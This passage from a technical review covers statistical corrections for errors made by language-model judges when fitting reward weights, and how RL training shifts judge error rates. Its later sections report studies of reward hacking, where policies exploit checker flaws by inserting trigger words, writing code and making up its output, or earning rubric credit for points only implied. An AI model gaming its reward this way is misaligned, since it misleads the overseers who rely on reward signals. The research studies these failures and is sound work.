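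TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that specifying the error model is often manageable, because a classifier's output depends only on its inputs, which researchers can in principle observe. This is harder for a language-model judge, because its input is the entire text of the prompt and response. Developers have to reduce that text to a few variables, such as length, topic and dialect, and may leave out the one that triggers the errors. When they can't decide between error models, they can compare the corrected weights with the human-only weights. A large gap suggests that the error model is wrong, provided the human-only weights are precise enough.

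Errors in the human labels also distort the error model. In an earlier example, they made the judge's sensitivity look like 0.67 instead of 0.90. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects for this by working backward from the observed table of human and judge answers. The correction recovers the 0.90 exactly in this example, but it requires known human error rates and assumes that people and the judge err independently given the true answer.

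### Uses with language-model judges

The closest published examples come from economics and evaluation research, and none of them involves fitting the weights of a reward. Battaglia and colleagues examined job postings that a classifier built on a language model had labeled as remote or not. They regressed wages on those labels by occupation and corrected for false positives. Although the classifier was highly accurate, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

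Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, modeled the errors of seven open-weight judges that decided whether an answer matched a reference. They asked each judge about 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. A standard way to use such repeats is to assume that a judge's ten answers are independent given the true label, and to infer its error rates from how often the answers agree.

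The independence assumption failed badly. On one of the two benchmarks, ten answers contained only as much information as one or two independent ones. Across all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, the standard model underestimated the sum of the two error rates, with a median shortfall of 0.31. None of its 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate contained the rate measured from human labels. The model treats consistency as evidence of accuracy, even when a judge is repeating the same mistake. A weight correction based on its estimated error rates would therefore be much too small.

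Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated answers. On the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this raised the coverage of the intervals for the false-alarm rate from zero to 90%. But when J was below 0.2, prevalence estimates made without human labels were still off by 0.34 on average. Labeling 10% of items greatly improved prevalence estimates but not the classification of individual items. Zhang and Martinez describe an extension to regressions with covariates but didn't test it numerically.

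*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) presents a method for correcting regression coefficients directly, without human labels. The method needs at least three imperfect labels for each text, for example from different language models. It assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true label and observed features of the text, such as an embedding, are known. Under that assumption, it estimates each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the models and uses those rates to correct linear, logistic and many other regressions. The method performed well in a validation study where the assumption held only approximately.

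The assumption is questionable for judges of chatbot responses. Rao and Callison-Burch found that different language models often gave the same wrong answer. An embedding may not capture what misled them. Egami and Shin suggest using models from different families and varying the prompts. Their method can also test the assumption when there are more than three labels, and they show how to add any available human labels.

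## Correcting weights without modeling the judge's errors

The methods in the previous section work only as well as their model of the judge's errors. A developer can avoid modeling the errors by fitting the weights twice on the validation subset, once with human labels and once with the judge's answers. The difference between the two fits measures how the judge's errors changed the weights, whatever caused those errors.

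Estimators built on this idea are consistent, meaning that they approach the weights true labels would give as the data grow. This holds even if the judge's errors are differential, correlated across criteria or concentrated in one dialect. It requires that the human labels be correct and that the labeled subset be drawn at random from the fitting data with known probabilities. The estimated weights are usually less precise than those from a correct error model.

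### Three fits and a subtraction

Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call the simplest such estimator Predict-Then-Debias and trace it to a 2000 paper by Chen and Chen. It suits reward fits because it allows errors in the inputs to a regression, which is where judged criteria enter. The formula is

corrected weight = judge-label fit on the unchecked data + (human-label fit on the subset − judge-label fit on the subset)

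Take the earlier criterion that 5% of responses meet, with a true weight of 2.0 and a naive weight of 0.63. If the subset gives 1.90 with human labels and 0.55 with the judge's answers, the corrected weight is

0.63 + (1.90 − 0.55) = 1.98

The first term is precise but biased, and the bracket estimates the bias. The sum can also be written as 1.90 + (0.63 − 0.55). The judge-label fit was 0.08 lower on the subset than on the unchecked data, which suggests that the subset produced low weights by chance, so the correction adds 0.08 to the human-label fit.

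With several criteria, each fit returns a full set of weights, and the same subtraction corrects them all. In the apology example, errors in judging "declines" gave apologies a spurious weight of 0.36. On the subset, the judge-label fit would also give apologies a weight of about 0.36, and the human-label fit would give them about zero, so the correction removes the spurious weight without anyone having to know its source. People have to label every misjudged criterion on each response they check, because the human-label fit needs all of them.

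The method runs the fitting procedure three times and works with almost any procedure. Kluger and colleagues apply it to quantile regression, whose loss has a kink like the hinge loss, so it could probably work for a fit like Mu and colleagues' too. All three fits would need the same weight decay, or the subtraction would partly reflect a difference in penalties.

### How far to rely on the judge

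When the judge is poor, the subtraction adds noise. If half of responses meet a criterion and J is 0.1, the chance errors in the two subset fits are almost unrelated, so subtracting one fit from the other does not cancel them. In a least-squares fit where the criterion explains little of the variation in ratings, the corrected weight then has 1.8 times the variance of the weight fitted to the human labels alone.

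Kluger and colleagues therefore multiply the judge-label fits by a tuning matrix Ω:

corrected weights = human-label fit + Ω × (judge-label fit on the unchecked data − judge-label fit on the subset)

If Ω is zero, the judge has no influence, and if Ω is the identity matrix, this is the original formula. Any fixed Ω keeps the estimate consistent, because the two judge-label fits approach the same value. The variance is smallest at

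Ω = Cov(human-label fit, judge-label fit on the subset) × [Var(judge-label fit on the subset) + Var(judge-label fit on the unchecked data)]⁻¹

For a single criterion with nondifferential error, a small subset and noisy ratings, this works out to J. In the example above, J is 0.80, so the tuned weight is 1.90 + 0.80 × 0.08, or 1.96.

The tuned estimate's variance, as a fraction of the variance from human labels alone, is 1 − (1 − share checked) × c², where c is the correlation between each response's influence on the human-label fit and its influence on the judge-label fit. Under the same assumptions, c² is at most J × λ, the reliability of the judge's answers. The table applies this to the 0.90/0.90 judge when people check only a small share of the data.

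| Criterion and data | Reliability | Variance relative to human labels alone | Equivalent to multiplying the labels by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence, single responses | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 5% prevalence, single responses | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 50% prevalence, pairs with r = 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 5% prevalence, pairs with r = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.1 |

The unchecked data help least where the naive weight is most wrong. In the 50% paired example, using maximum likelihood with a correct error model was equivalent to having about 2.5 times as many labels. The figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because people in that example checked only pairs on which the judge's answers differed.

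With 20 criteria, Ω has 400 entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred labels. Kluger and colleagues recommend a diagonal matrix, which has only 20 entries to estimate. In their experiments, the full matrix gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the diagonal one, but they contained the true value slightly less often. With no tuning, some intervals were much wider than those from human labels alone.

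Kluger and colleagues compute the intervals with the bootstrap. The developer draws a new dataset from the original with replacement, repeats the three fits, combines them using Ω, and does this perhaps 2,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A fit that takes two minutes would take almost three days to repeat 2,000 times, so they also offer a shortcut. It repeats only the two small fits and draws the result of the large one from a normal distribution, using the standard errors that ordinary software reports. If several pairs come from one prompt, the developer should sample and redraw whole prompts, since treating the pairs as independent can make the intervals too narrow.

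### Experiments with predicted inputs

Earlier tests of such methods had mostly looked at errors in the outcome variable. Kluger and colleagues ran seven experiments on four datasets, and six of the experiments used predictions in place of some explanatory variables. They started with data that included every true value, hid those values outside a subset of 500 to 1,000 cases, and repeated each experiment 500 times.

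The experiment most similar to scoring a yes/no criterion used US Census survey data to regress income on age and disability status. A model trained on the previous year's survey predicted disability, and the subset gave the true status for about 1,000 of the 6,000 people. Other experiments used satellite-based estimates of road length, night-time light, population and tree cover. In three of these, the outcome was also predicted, as it is when one judge supplies both the criterion scores and the preferences.

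Some naive coefficients were off by a third or more, and often the error was not toward zero. The tuned estimates centered on the true values and had narrower intervals than estimates from human labels alone. Their 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, or slightly more. This is good evidence that the method works with misjudged inputs. But the regressions had only two or three explanatory variables, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work with 20 criteria and 300 labels.

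### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach corrects the equations that determine the weights instead of the finished weights. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduce the approach using averages. Suppose the judge flags 14% of responses. People check a random sample of 200 and flag 11, while the judge flagged 30. The judge overstates the rate in this sample by 9.5 percentage points, a difference Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. Subtracting it from 14% gives a corrected prevalence of 4.5%.

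Fitting a regression means finding the weights at which the average gradient of its loss is zero. Here the rectifier is the average change in that gradient when human labels replace the judge's. If only the preferences come from the judge, each pair that a person has checked contributes to the rectifier its score differences multiplied by (judge's choice − person's choice), with each choice coded as 1 or 0.

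In the earlier example of length bias, the judge picked the longer of two otherwise equal responses 62% of the time, while people had no preference. With the length difference coded as 1 or −1, the rectifier for length is 0.12. Subtracting this rectifier, which can't be computed from the judge's choices alone, lowers the fitted length weight from 0.5 to zero.

The method runs into trouble when the judge also supplies the criterion scores. Fitting software relies on the loss being convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. The corrected loss is

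loss with judge labels on the unchecked data − loss with judge labels on the subset + loss with human labels on the subset

and subtracting one bowl from another may not leave a bowl. If only the preferences differ between judge and human labels, the curved parts of the two subset losses are identical and cancel, because the curvature of a logistic loss depends on the criterion scores and not on who won. If the criterion scores differ, the curved parts don't cancel. Kluger and colleagues point out that the corrected loss can then be nonconvex, which violates the conditions for valid intervals.

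A least-squares fit on pair differences shows how this happens. For a single criterion, the curvature of the loss is proportional to the share of pairs whose two responses have different labels. At a prevalence of 5% and r = 0.8, the true labels differ in 19.2% of pairs according to the 0.90/0.90 judge, but in only 1.9% in reality. If people check 300 pairs, the judge's answers might differ in 64 of them (21.3%) and the human labels in 4 (1.3%). The corrected curvature is then proportional to 19.2 − 21.3 + 1.3 = −0.8, so the loss falls without limit as the weight grows. The curvature is negative in about a fifth of random samples of 300 pairs.

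Predict-Then-Debias avoids this because each of its three fits minimizes an ordinary loss. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also corrects the estimates instead of the loss, partly for this reason and partly because existing software can do the fits. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) corrects the loss, but with a linear term that adds no curvature. When both approaches work, either can be more precise, and Kluger and colleagues give examples of each case.

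Zhang, Ye and Li (2026), in *Bias-Aware External-Model-Assisted Inference in High-Dimensional Regression*, point out that prediction-powered inference gains nothing when a judge's overall score is exactly a weighted sum of the criteria in the regression. Regressing that score on the criteria then returns the judge's weights on both the unchecked data and the human-labeled subset. These two sets of weights cancel, leaving the least-squares fit on human labels, however many judge scores are collected. If the judge's score is not a weighted sum of the criteria, the unchecked data can help, but without tuning they can also make the estimates noisier.

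### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct the labels themselves. Their method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), first trains a model to predict the human label from the judge's label and other features. Each item then gets a pseudo-label:

pseudo-label = g + (C / s) × (y − g)

where g is the model's prediction, y is the human label, C is 1 if people checked the item and 0 if they didn't, and s is the probability that they would check it.

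Suppose that in a group of pairs, people choose response A 60% of the time, the model predicts 0.70, and people check 5% of the pairs. An unchecked pair gets a pseudo-label of 0.70. A checked pair gets 0.70 + 20 × 0.30 = 6.7 if the person chose A, and 0.70 − 20 × 0.70 = −13.3 if the person chose B. The checked values make no sense as individual preferences, but the pseudo-labels for the whole group average 0.60, the true rate. A regression depends on the outcomes only through averages, so in large samples it gives the right weights no matter how bad the predictions are.

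The average is right only because the factor of 20 matches the true chance that a pair is checked. The developer therefore has to know that chance for every pair, and it can't be zero for any of them.

The prediction model also must not be trained on the labels used to correct its predictions, or y − g would be too small and the correction too weak. DSL prevents this by cross-fitting. It splits the data into, say, five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four.

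Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 10,000 congressional bills, using GPT-3's labels to study which legislators proposed bills on the economy. When GPT-3 was 68% accurate, DSL's typical error was 14% lower than with human labels alone. Giving GPT-3 five worked examples made its labels more accurate and increased the reduction in error to 31%.

The pseudo-labels are meant for outcomes. Using them in place of a criterion's scores would greatly shrink that criterion's weight, because they equal the truth plus a large unrelated error, and this kind of error in an input shrinks its weight. In the example where people check 5% of responses, the weight of 2.0 would come out as 0.13 if the predictions are calibrated, compared with 0.63 for the naive fit. Egami and Shin describe a more general form of DSL that corrects each item's contribution to the fitting equations and also works for misjudged inputs.

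Ordinary DSL treats the human labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this assumption for a common arrangement in which two people label each checked item and an expert reviews only some of those items. Their method, which corrects outcomes but not criterion scores, applies the DSL formula twice. It first uses the expert's labels to correct the other people's, then uses those corrected labels to correct the judge's. The expert can review disagreements more often but must have some chance of seeing every checked item, because two people can agree on a wrong label. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the method reduced typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, as long as the other labels were informative.

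### How the corrections perform on real annotations

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) made the first direct comparison of prediction-powered inference and DSL in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They used four text datasets with expert labels, and BERT, Phi-4, DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet annotated the texts. Each analysis was a logistic regression with four explanatory variables, and they repeated every setting 250 times with different samples of expert labels. They used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

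On average, both methods came closer to the coefficients from the fully labeled data than expert labels alone did, and DSL usually came closest. But on one dataset, Misinfo-general, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out poor convergence and preprocessing as causes, and found that agreement between the experts and the models didn't predict the failure. They suspect the cause is instability from dividing by sampling probabilities, but haven't confirmed it.

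All of the errors in this benchmark were in the outcome, so the results are relevant to preferences chosen by a judge but don't test corrections for misjudged criteria. The benchmark also left out Predict-Then-Debias.

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested corrections on a much larger scale, again with errors only in the outcome. It used labels from 18 language models on 37 annotation tasks to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the language model's labels changed whether a difference was statistically significant, or reversed a significant difference. Without correction, the error rate was 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

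The study then compared 21 combinations of a way to choose texts for human labeling, a way to use the labels and a language model. One of the corrections was confidence-driven inference, from *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*. This method samples more of the texts that the language model is likely to get wrong. It also estimates a tuning parameter that, much like Ω, sets how much the language model's labels count.

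Simply replacing some of the language model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone worked best on average, and led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

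This result is discouraging for the corrections, but it applies only partly to reward weights. A reward uses the size of a weight whether or not the weight is statistically significant, so a wide interval does less harm there than in a hypothesis test. The tasks also had at most about 10,000 texts each, so 1,000 human labels already covered at least a tenth of the data. A correction could therefore improve the estimates less than it could in a large reward fit.

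### When the corrected weights are worse

Kluger and colleagues prove that with the best Ω and enough data, their estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. The naive weights can still be closer to the truth because they vary little from sample to sample, even though they are biased. In one test, Egami and colleagues estimated how common different emotions were in a set of texts, with 100 human labels available. The typical error was 2.9 percentage points for uncorrected labels, 3.2 for DSL and 3.7 for human labels alone.

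A reward with 20 criteria can easily be in this position. Suppose the criteria are unrelated, each has a prevalence of 50% and a within-pair correlation of 0.8, and the 0.90/0.90 judge scores them all. If people check 300 pairs, the true labels on any one criterion differ in only about 30 of them. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the standard error of a weight is then roughly 1/√(30 × 0.2), or 0.41, where 0.2 is a typical value of p(1 − p) for a win probability p. Also using the unchecked data lowers the standard error to 0.35 at best.

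| True weight | Naive weight | Error of the naive weight | Typical error after correction, 300 pairs | Typical error after correction, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.08 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

With 300 checked pairs, the correction clearly improves the large weights but makes the smallest ones worse. If 18 of the criteria have a true weight of 0.25 and two have a true weight of 1.0, the naive weights as a set are 1.21 from the true weights, while the corrected weights are typically 1.57 away. With 1,000 checked pairs, the corrected weights are 0.86 away, which makes them the better choice.

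Weights are harder to estimate for real criteria, which can be correlated or rare. If the other criteria explain half of a criterion's variation, the standard error of its weight rises by about 40%. If a criterion is rare, the human-label fit may not produce a finite weight for it. At a prevalence of 5%, the true labels differ in only about six of 300 pairs. With a true weight of −1.5 and all else equal, there is a 30% chance that the response meeting the criterion loses in all six, which makes the fitted weight minus infinity.

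A developer can check for this by comparing each corrected weight with the naive one. On average, the squared gap between them exceeds the squared bias by the variance of the gap, which can be estimated with the bootstrap. If the naive weight has little sampling error, correcting is worthwhile when the gap is more than about 1.4 standard errors. The test is unreliable for any single weight, so it is better to sum the squared gaps and the variances over all the criteria. In the example with 300 pairs, the squared gaps would total about 3.9 and the variances 2.5, which leaves 1.5 for the squared bias. The correction adds more than that in variance (2.5), so the naive weights are the better choice.

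A simulation can answer the same question before any labeling. The developer assumes plausible weights and error rates, generates data with a subset of the planned size, and compares how far the naive and corrected weights fall from the assumed ones. This needs an error model, but a rough one is enough because it is only used to choose between methods. Afterward, the developer can run a third check on held-out pairs with human preferences. The criterion scores in those pairs also have to come from people, because judge scores would favor the naive weights, which were fitted to predict preferences from those scores.

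The developer can also apply only part of the correction. The best fraction is the squared bias divided by the sum of the squared bias and the variance, here 1.5/3.9, or about 0.37. Moving the naive weights that fraction of the way toward the corrected ones reduces their distance from the true weights to about 0.96, closer than either set. Zhang and colleagues use a related shrinkage for regressions in which only the outcome needs human labels. In practice the developer has to estimate the fraction from the same few hundred labels, which reduces the gain, and the usual confidence intervals don't apply to the partly corrected weights.

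## How training against the reward changes the judge's error rates

Once the weights are fixed, the policy is trained on the weighted reward for hundreds of steps. Only some distortions in the weights affect that training. The judge's error rates also change during training, because they depend on which responses the judge reads, and training changes those responses.

### Which distortions cancel

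Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. GRPO computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If judge error shrinks every weight to 40% of its true size, the numerator and denominator both shrink to 40%, so the advantages stay the same. For the same reason, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that subtracting the false-alarm rate from a yes/no reward and dividing by J (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) changes nothing under GRPO. With several criteria, dividing each one by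 its own J does change the advantages, because it changes the ratios between the criteria's weights.

The cancellation requires every part of the reward to shrink by the same factor, but in Mu and colleagues' design, the helpfulness model's score doesn't shrink. In the earlier example, complying earned 1.2 extra points for helpfulness and a penalty of 2. Halving the penalty to 1 puts complying ahead, and no normalization can restore the original order.

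When training penalizes drift from the starting model, rescaling all the weights can also change the result. Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Halving every weight then has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If the judge is perfect and the penalty strength is 1, a behavior that starts in 50% of responses ends in 88% with a weight of 2 and in 73% with a weight of 1. Standard GRPO applies the penalty after normalizing the rewards, so multiplying every weight by the same factor has no effect.

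Rescaling the reward can't correct a distorted ratio between two weights. In an earlier example, people minded two flaws equally, but the common one got a weight of −1.20 and the rare one −0.47. A response with only the common flaw should tie with a response with only the rare flaw, but the fitted weights put the second ahead by 0.73. In a group of two, GRPO converts any lead into advantages of +0.71 and −0.71, so it pushes the policy toward the rare flaw as strongly as it would if the lead were much larger. The distorted ratio is harmless only in groups whose responses differ on a single criterion, because the advantages then depend only on the sign of that criterion's weight.

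In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to this loss of information. With two yes/no criteria of equal weight, GRPO can't distinguish a response that meets one criterion from one that meets both. Their method normalizes each criterion separately within the group before applying the weights, and it beat GRPO on tool use, math and coding. But each weight now multiplies a standardized score, which changes what the weight means. If the judge's yes rates within groups match the earlier example (50% for the common flaw and 14% for the rare one), the effective ratio between the two penalties falls from 2.5 to 1.8, which happens to be closer to the correct ratio of 1. But as a flaw becomes rarer, each remaining yes counts for more, and most of those yeses are false alarms.

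### How selection changes error rates

Suppose "cites a source" has a positive weight and 20% of responses truly meet it. The 0.90/0.90 judge credits 18 of every 20 responses that cite a source and 8 of every 80 that don't. Suppose also that the judge always gives the same response the same answer, so each wrong credit depends on something in the text, such as a vague mention of "studies". With a drift penalty of strength 1 and no other differences in reward, training multiplies the odds of a credited response by e^w, where w is the weight, as in the earlier refusal example. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same multiplicative form for a single penalized training step.

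| Weight | Judge credits | Truly meet it | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 49% | 35% | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 72% | 51% | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 95% | 66% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The judge is the same in every row. Among responses that don't cite a source, training with weight w multiplies the odds that the judge wrongly gives credit by e^w, so a large weight lowers the specificity much more than a small one. A correction that raises a weight from 1 to 2 would also lower the specificity from 0.77 to 0.55.

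When a criterion carries a penalty, training favors violations that the judge misses. With a weight of −2, the judge's sensitivity to violations falls from 0.90 to 0.55, while its specificity rises. Papers on this subject usually call any undeserved reward a false positive, so they count a missed violation as one.

Some corrections still work after these changes, but one that uses the old sensitivity and specificity would be wrong. Training multiplies right and wrong credits by the same factor, so 69% of the credited responses deserve their credit both before and after. The attenuation factor for single responses stays at 0.67, and refitting the weight to ratings of the new responses would give the same value.

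In practice, undeserved credit may be easier to earn than deserved credit. A vague mention of "studies" takes less space than a real citation and leaves room for content that other criteria reward. If responses with undeserved credit earn one extra point on other criteria, then at a weight of 2 only 45% of credits are deserved. The attenuation factor falls to 0.43, and a refitted weight would be about a third smaller. The factor also falls when a penalized flaw becomes rare, as in the earlier example where it halved.

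This selection doesn't happen if the judge's errors are random each time and don't depend on the text. The policy then has nothing to learn from the errors, and both error rates stay at 10%. Whether the policy can learn to exploit an error doesn't depend on whether the error is differential. Missed sarcasm, the earlier example of nondifferential error, only shrinks a weight during fitting, but the policy learns to be sarcastic from it during training.

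### Random errors mostly slow learning

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies published up to September 2026 on errors in automatic rewards. It concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. Most of the studies trained models on math or code, with a single right/wrong reward instead of a weighted sum.

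In Rad and colleagues' theory of random errors, the average advantage of a correct answer over an incorrect one under GRPO is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the policy still improves, but more slowly. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. They tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs while randomly flipping the verdicts of its unit tests. The model solved about 13% of new problems before training. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1.

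Their theory predicts that, without a drift penalty, every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to confirm this. Rad and colleagues show that with a penalty, the final accuracy depends on J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise lowers the final accuracy when the penalty is fixed. On grade-school math, a Qwen model trained without their correction reached 74.3% with clean rewards and 62.2% with rewards that marked 30% of wrong answers as right and 40% of right answers as wrong. On a harder math test, the same error rates lowered a Llama model's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

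Gupta and Joshi also state that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. They base this on Rad and colleagues' comparison at J = 0.3, where false positives alone gave 14.6% and false negatives alone gave 16.0%. The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) don't support this as a general rule. At J = 0.5, random false positives were worse than false negatives for the Qwen model but better for the OLMo model.

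Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, for the advice to prioritize precision, the share of a judge's credits that are deserved. But in the current version of that paper, Plesner and colleagues say their experiments can't establish a preference for precision. The paper does support the broader claim that training can tolerate some judge errors. When they inverted all the verdicts for 20% of groups, a coding model's late-training score stayed within one point of its score without the inversions, although the confidence interval included a loss of almost three points.

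### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues planted specific errors in an exact checker of arithmetic answers, so they could track the true accuracy throughout training. The table shows the final accuracy of two models.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
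| Rejects right answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejection did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid it. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic acceptance was much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps, so nearly every response earned the full reward and the model had little to learn from. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the models added it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but when it rewarded "python", they wrote code and made up its output.

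To find out why the results differed so much, Egashira and colleagues trained models with about 60 different three-word triggers. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse, and common phrases that accompanied right answers caused a plateau. Rare phrases that accompanied wrong answers disappeared during training. The error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. Versions of the checker that accepted near misses only above the right value, or only below it, started with fewer false positives than the version that accepted both, but gave worse results.

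These errors were artificial, and natural ones don't always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on unit tests that let some buggy programs pass. The share of undeserved passes stayed flat in two families and declined in the third. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

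Plesner and colleagues got a worse result when the judge was a language model that predicted whether code would pass its tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached when the tests were run instead. Each result comes from one training run. The two judges also scored different policies, so the gap in their measured precision partly reflects how often each policy's code was correct.

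### Exploitation in rubric rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (May 2026) ran the closest test of a composite reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. The four main runs paired each subject with each of two training judges, GPT-4o-mini (weak) and GPT-OSS-120B (strong). The runs otherwise used the same settings: GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and a small drift penalty.

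A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses but did not influence training. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each candidate judge with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per domain.

| Judge and domain | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
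| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row sums to 100%, apart from rounding, so the error figures are shares of all judgments, not one minus specificity or sensitivity. Calculating J from them requires the panel's yes rate. If the panel credited 30% of the medical criteria, J would be about 0.63 for the weak judge and 0.82 for the strong one.

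Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 held-out prompts per domain. They looked at criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Scores from the weak judge climbed steeply, while scores from the panel improved much less and leveled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better under the weak judge. Their exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

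The rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise either because the policy is earning more undeserved credit or because it is running out of real improvements. It therefore doesn't measure how specificity changed. The widening gap between the two sets of scores is better evidence that undeserved credit accumulated. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, suggest that quality suffered. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept its gains.

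Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it credited something the response implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have gained more credit from the judge's existing weaknesses without finding new kinds of weakness.

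The weights came with the criteria and were not fitted to the judge's answers, so the experiment shows judge error acting through the weights but is not evidence of error in the weights themselves. The exploitation rate pools criteria of all weights, so it can't confirm that heavier criteria attract more exploitation. Each configuration was trained only once, and the panel consists of language models that may share some of the judges' mistakes. The rate is a cautious estimate because it counts a credit as exploitation only when all three panel models reject it. These unanimous rejections matched those of human experts fairly well, with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100.

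Even with the strong judge, training worsened qualities that no criterion covered. In the medical run, panel models using the criteria preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the original model on 78.4%, mainly because the trained policy's answers were long and contained more errors. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded responses for including something. Responses met 27.6% of those criteria before training and 42.5% after. For a 0.90/0.90 judge, a shift of that size would raise the attenuation factor only from 0.73 to 0.79, so changes in prevalence can be almost harmless when a criterion stays common.

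### Refreshing the human-checked subset

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's error rates on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training. They treat drift in these rates during training as a hypothesis for judges that have a reference answer to compare with. Their main evidence comes from a judge without a reference answer, tested outside reinforcement learning, whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers got stronger.

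El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates for their correction once, from 20% of the data, and created the wrong answers by altering correct ones. Those altered answers may not resemble the mistakes a policy later learns to make. The researchers left re-estimation during training to future work.

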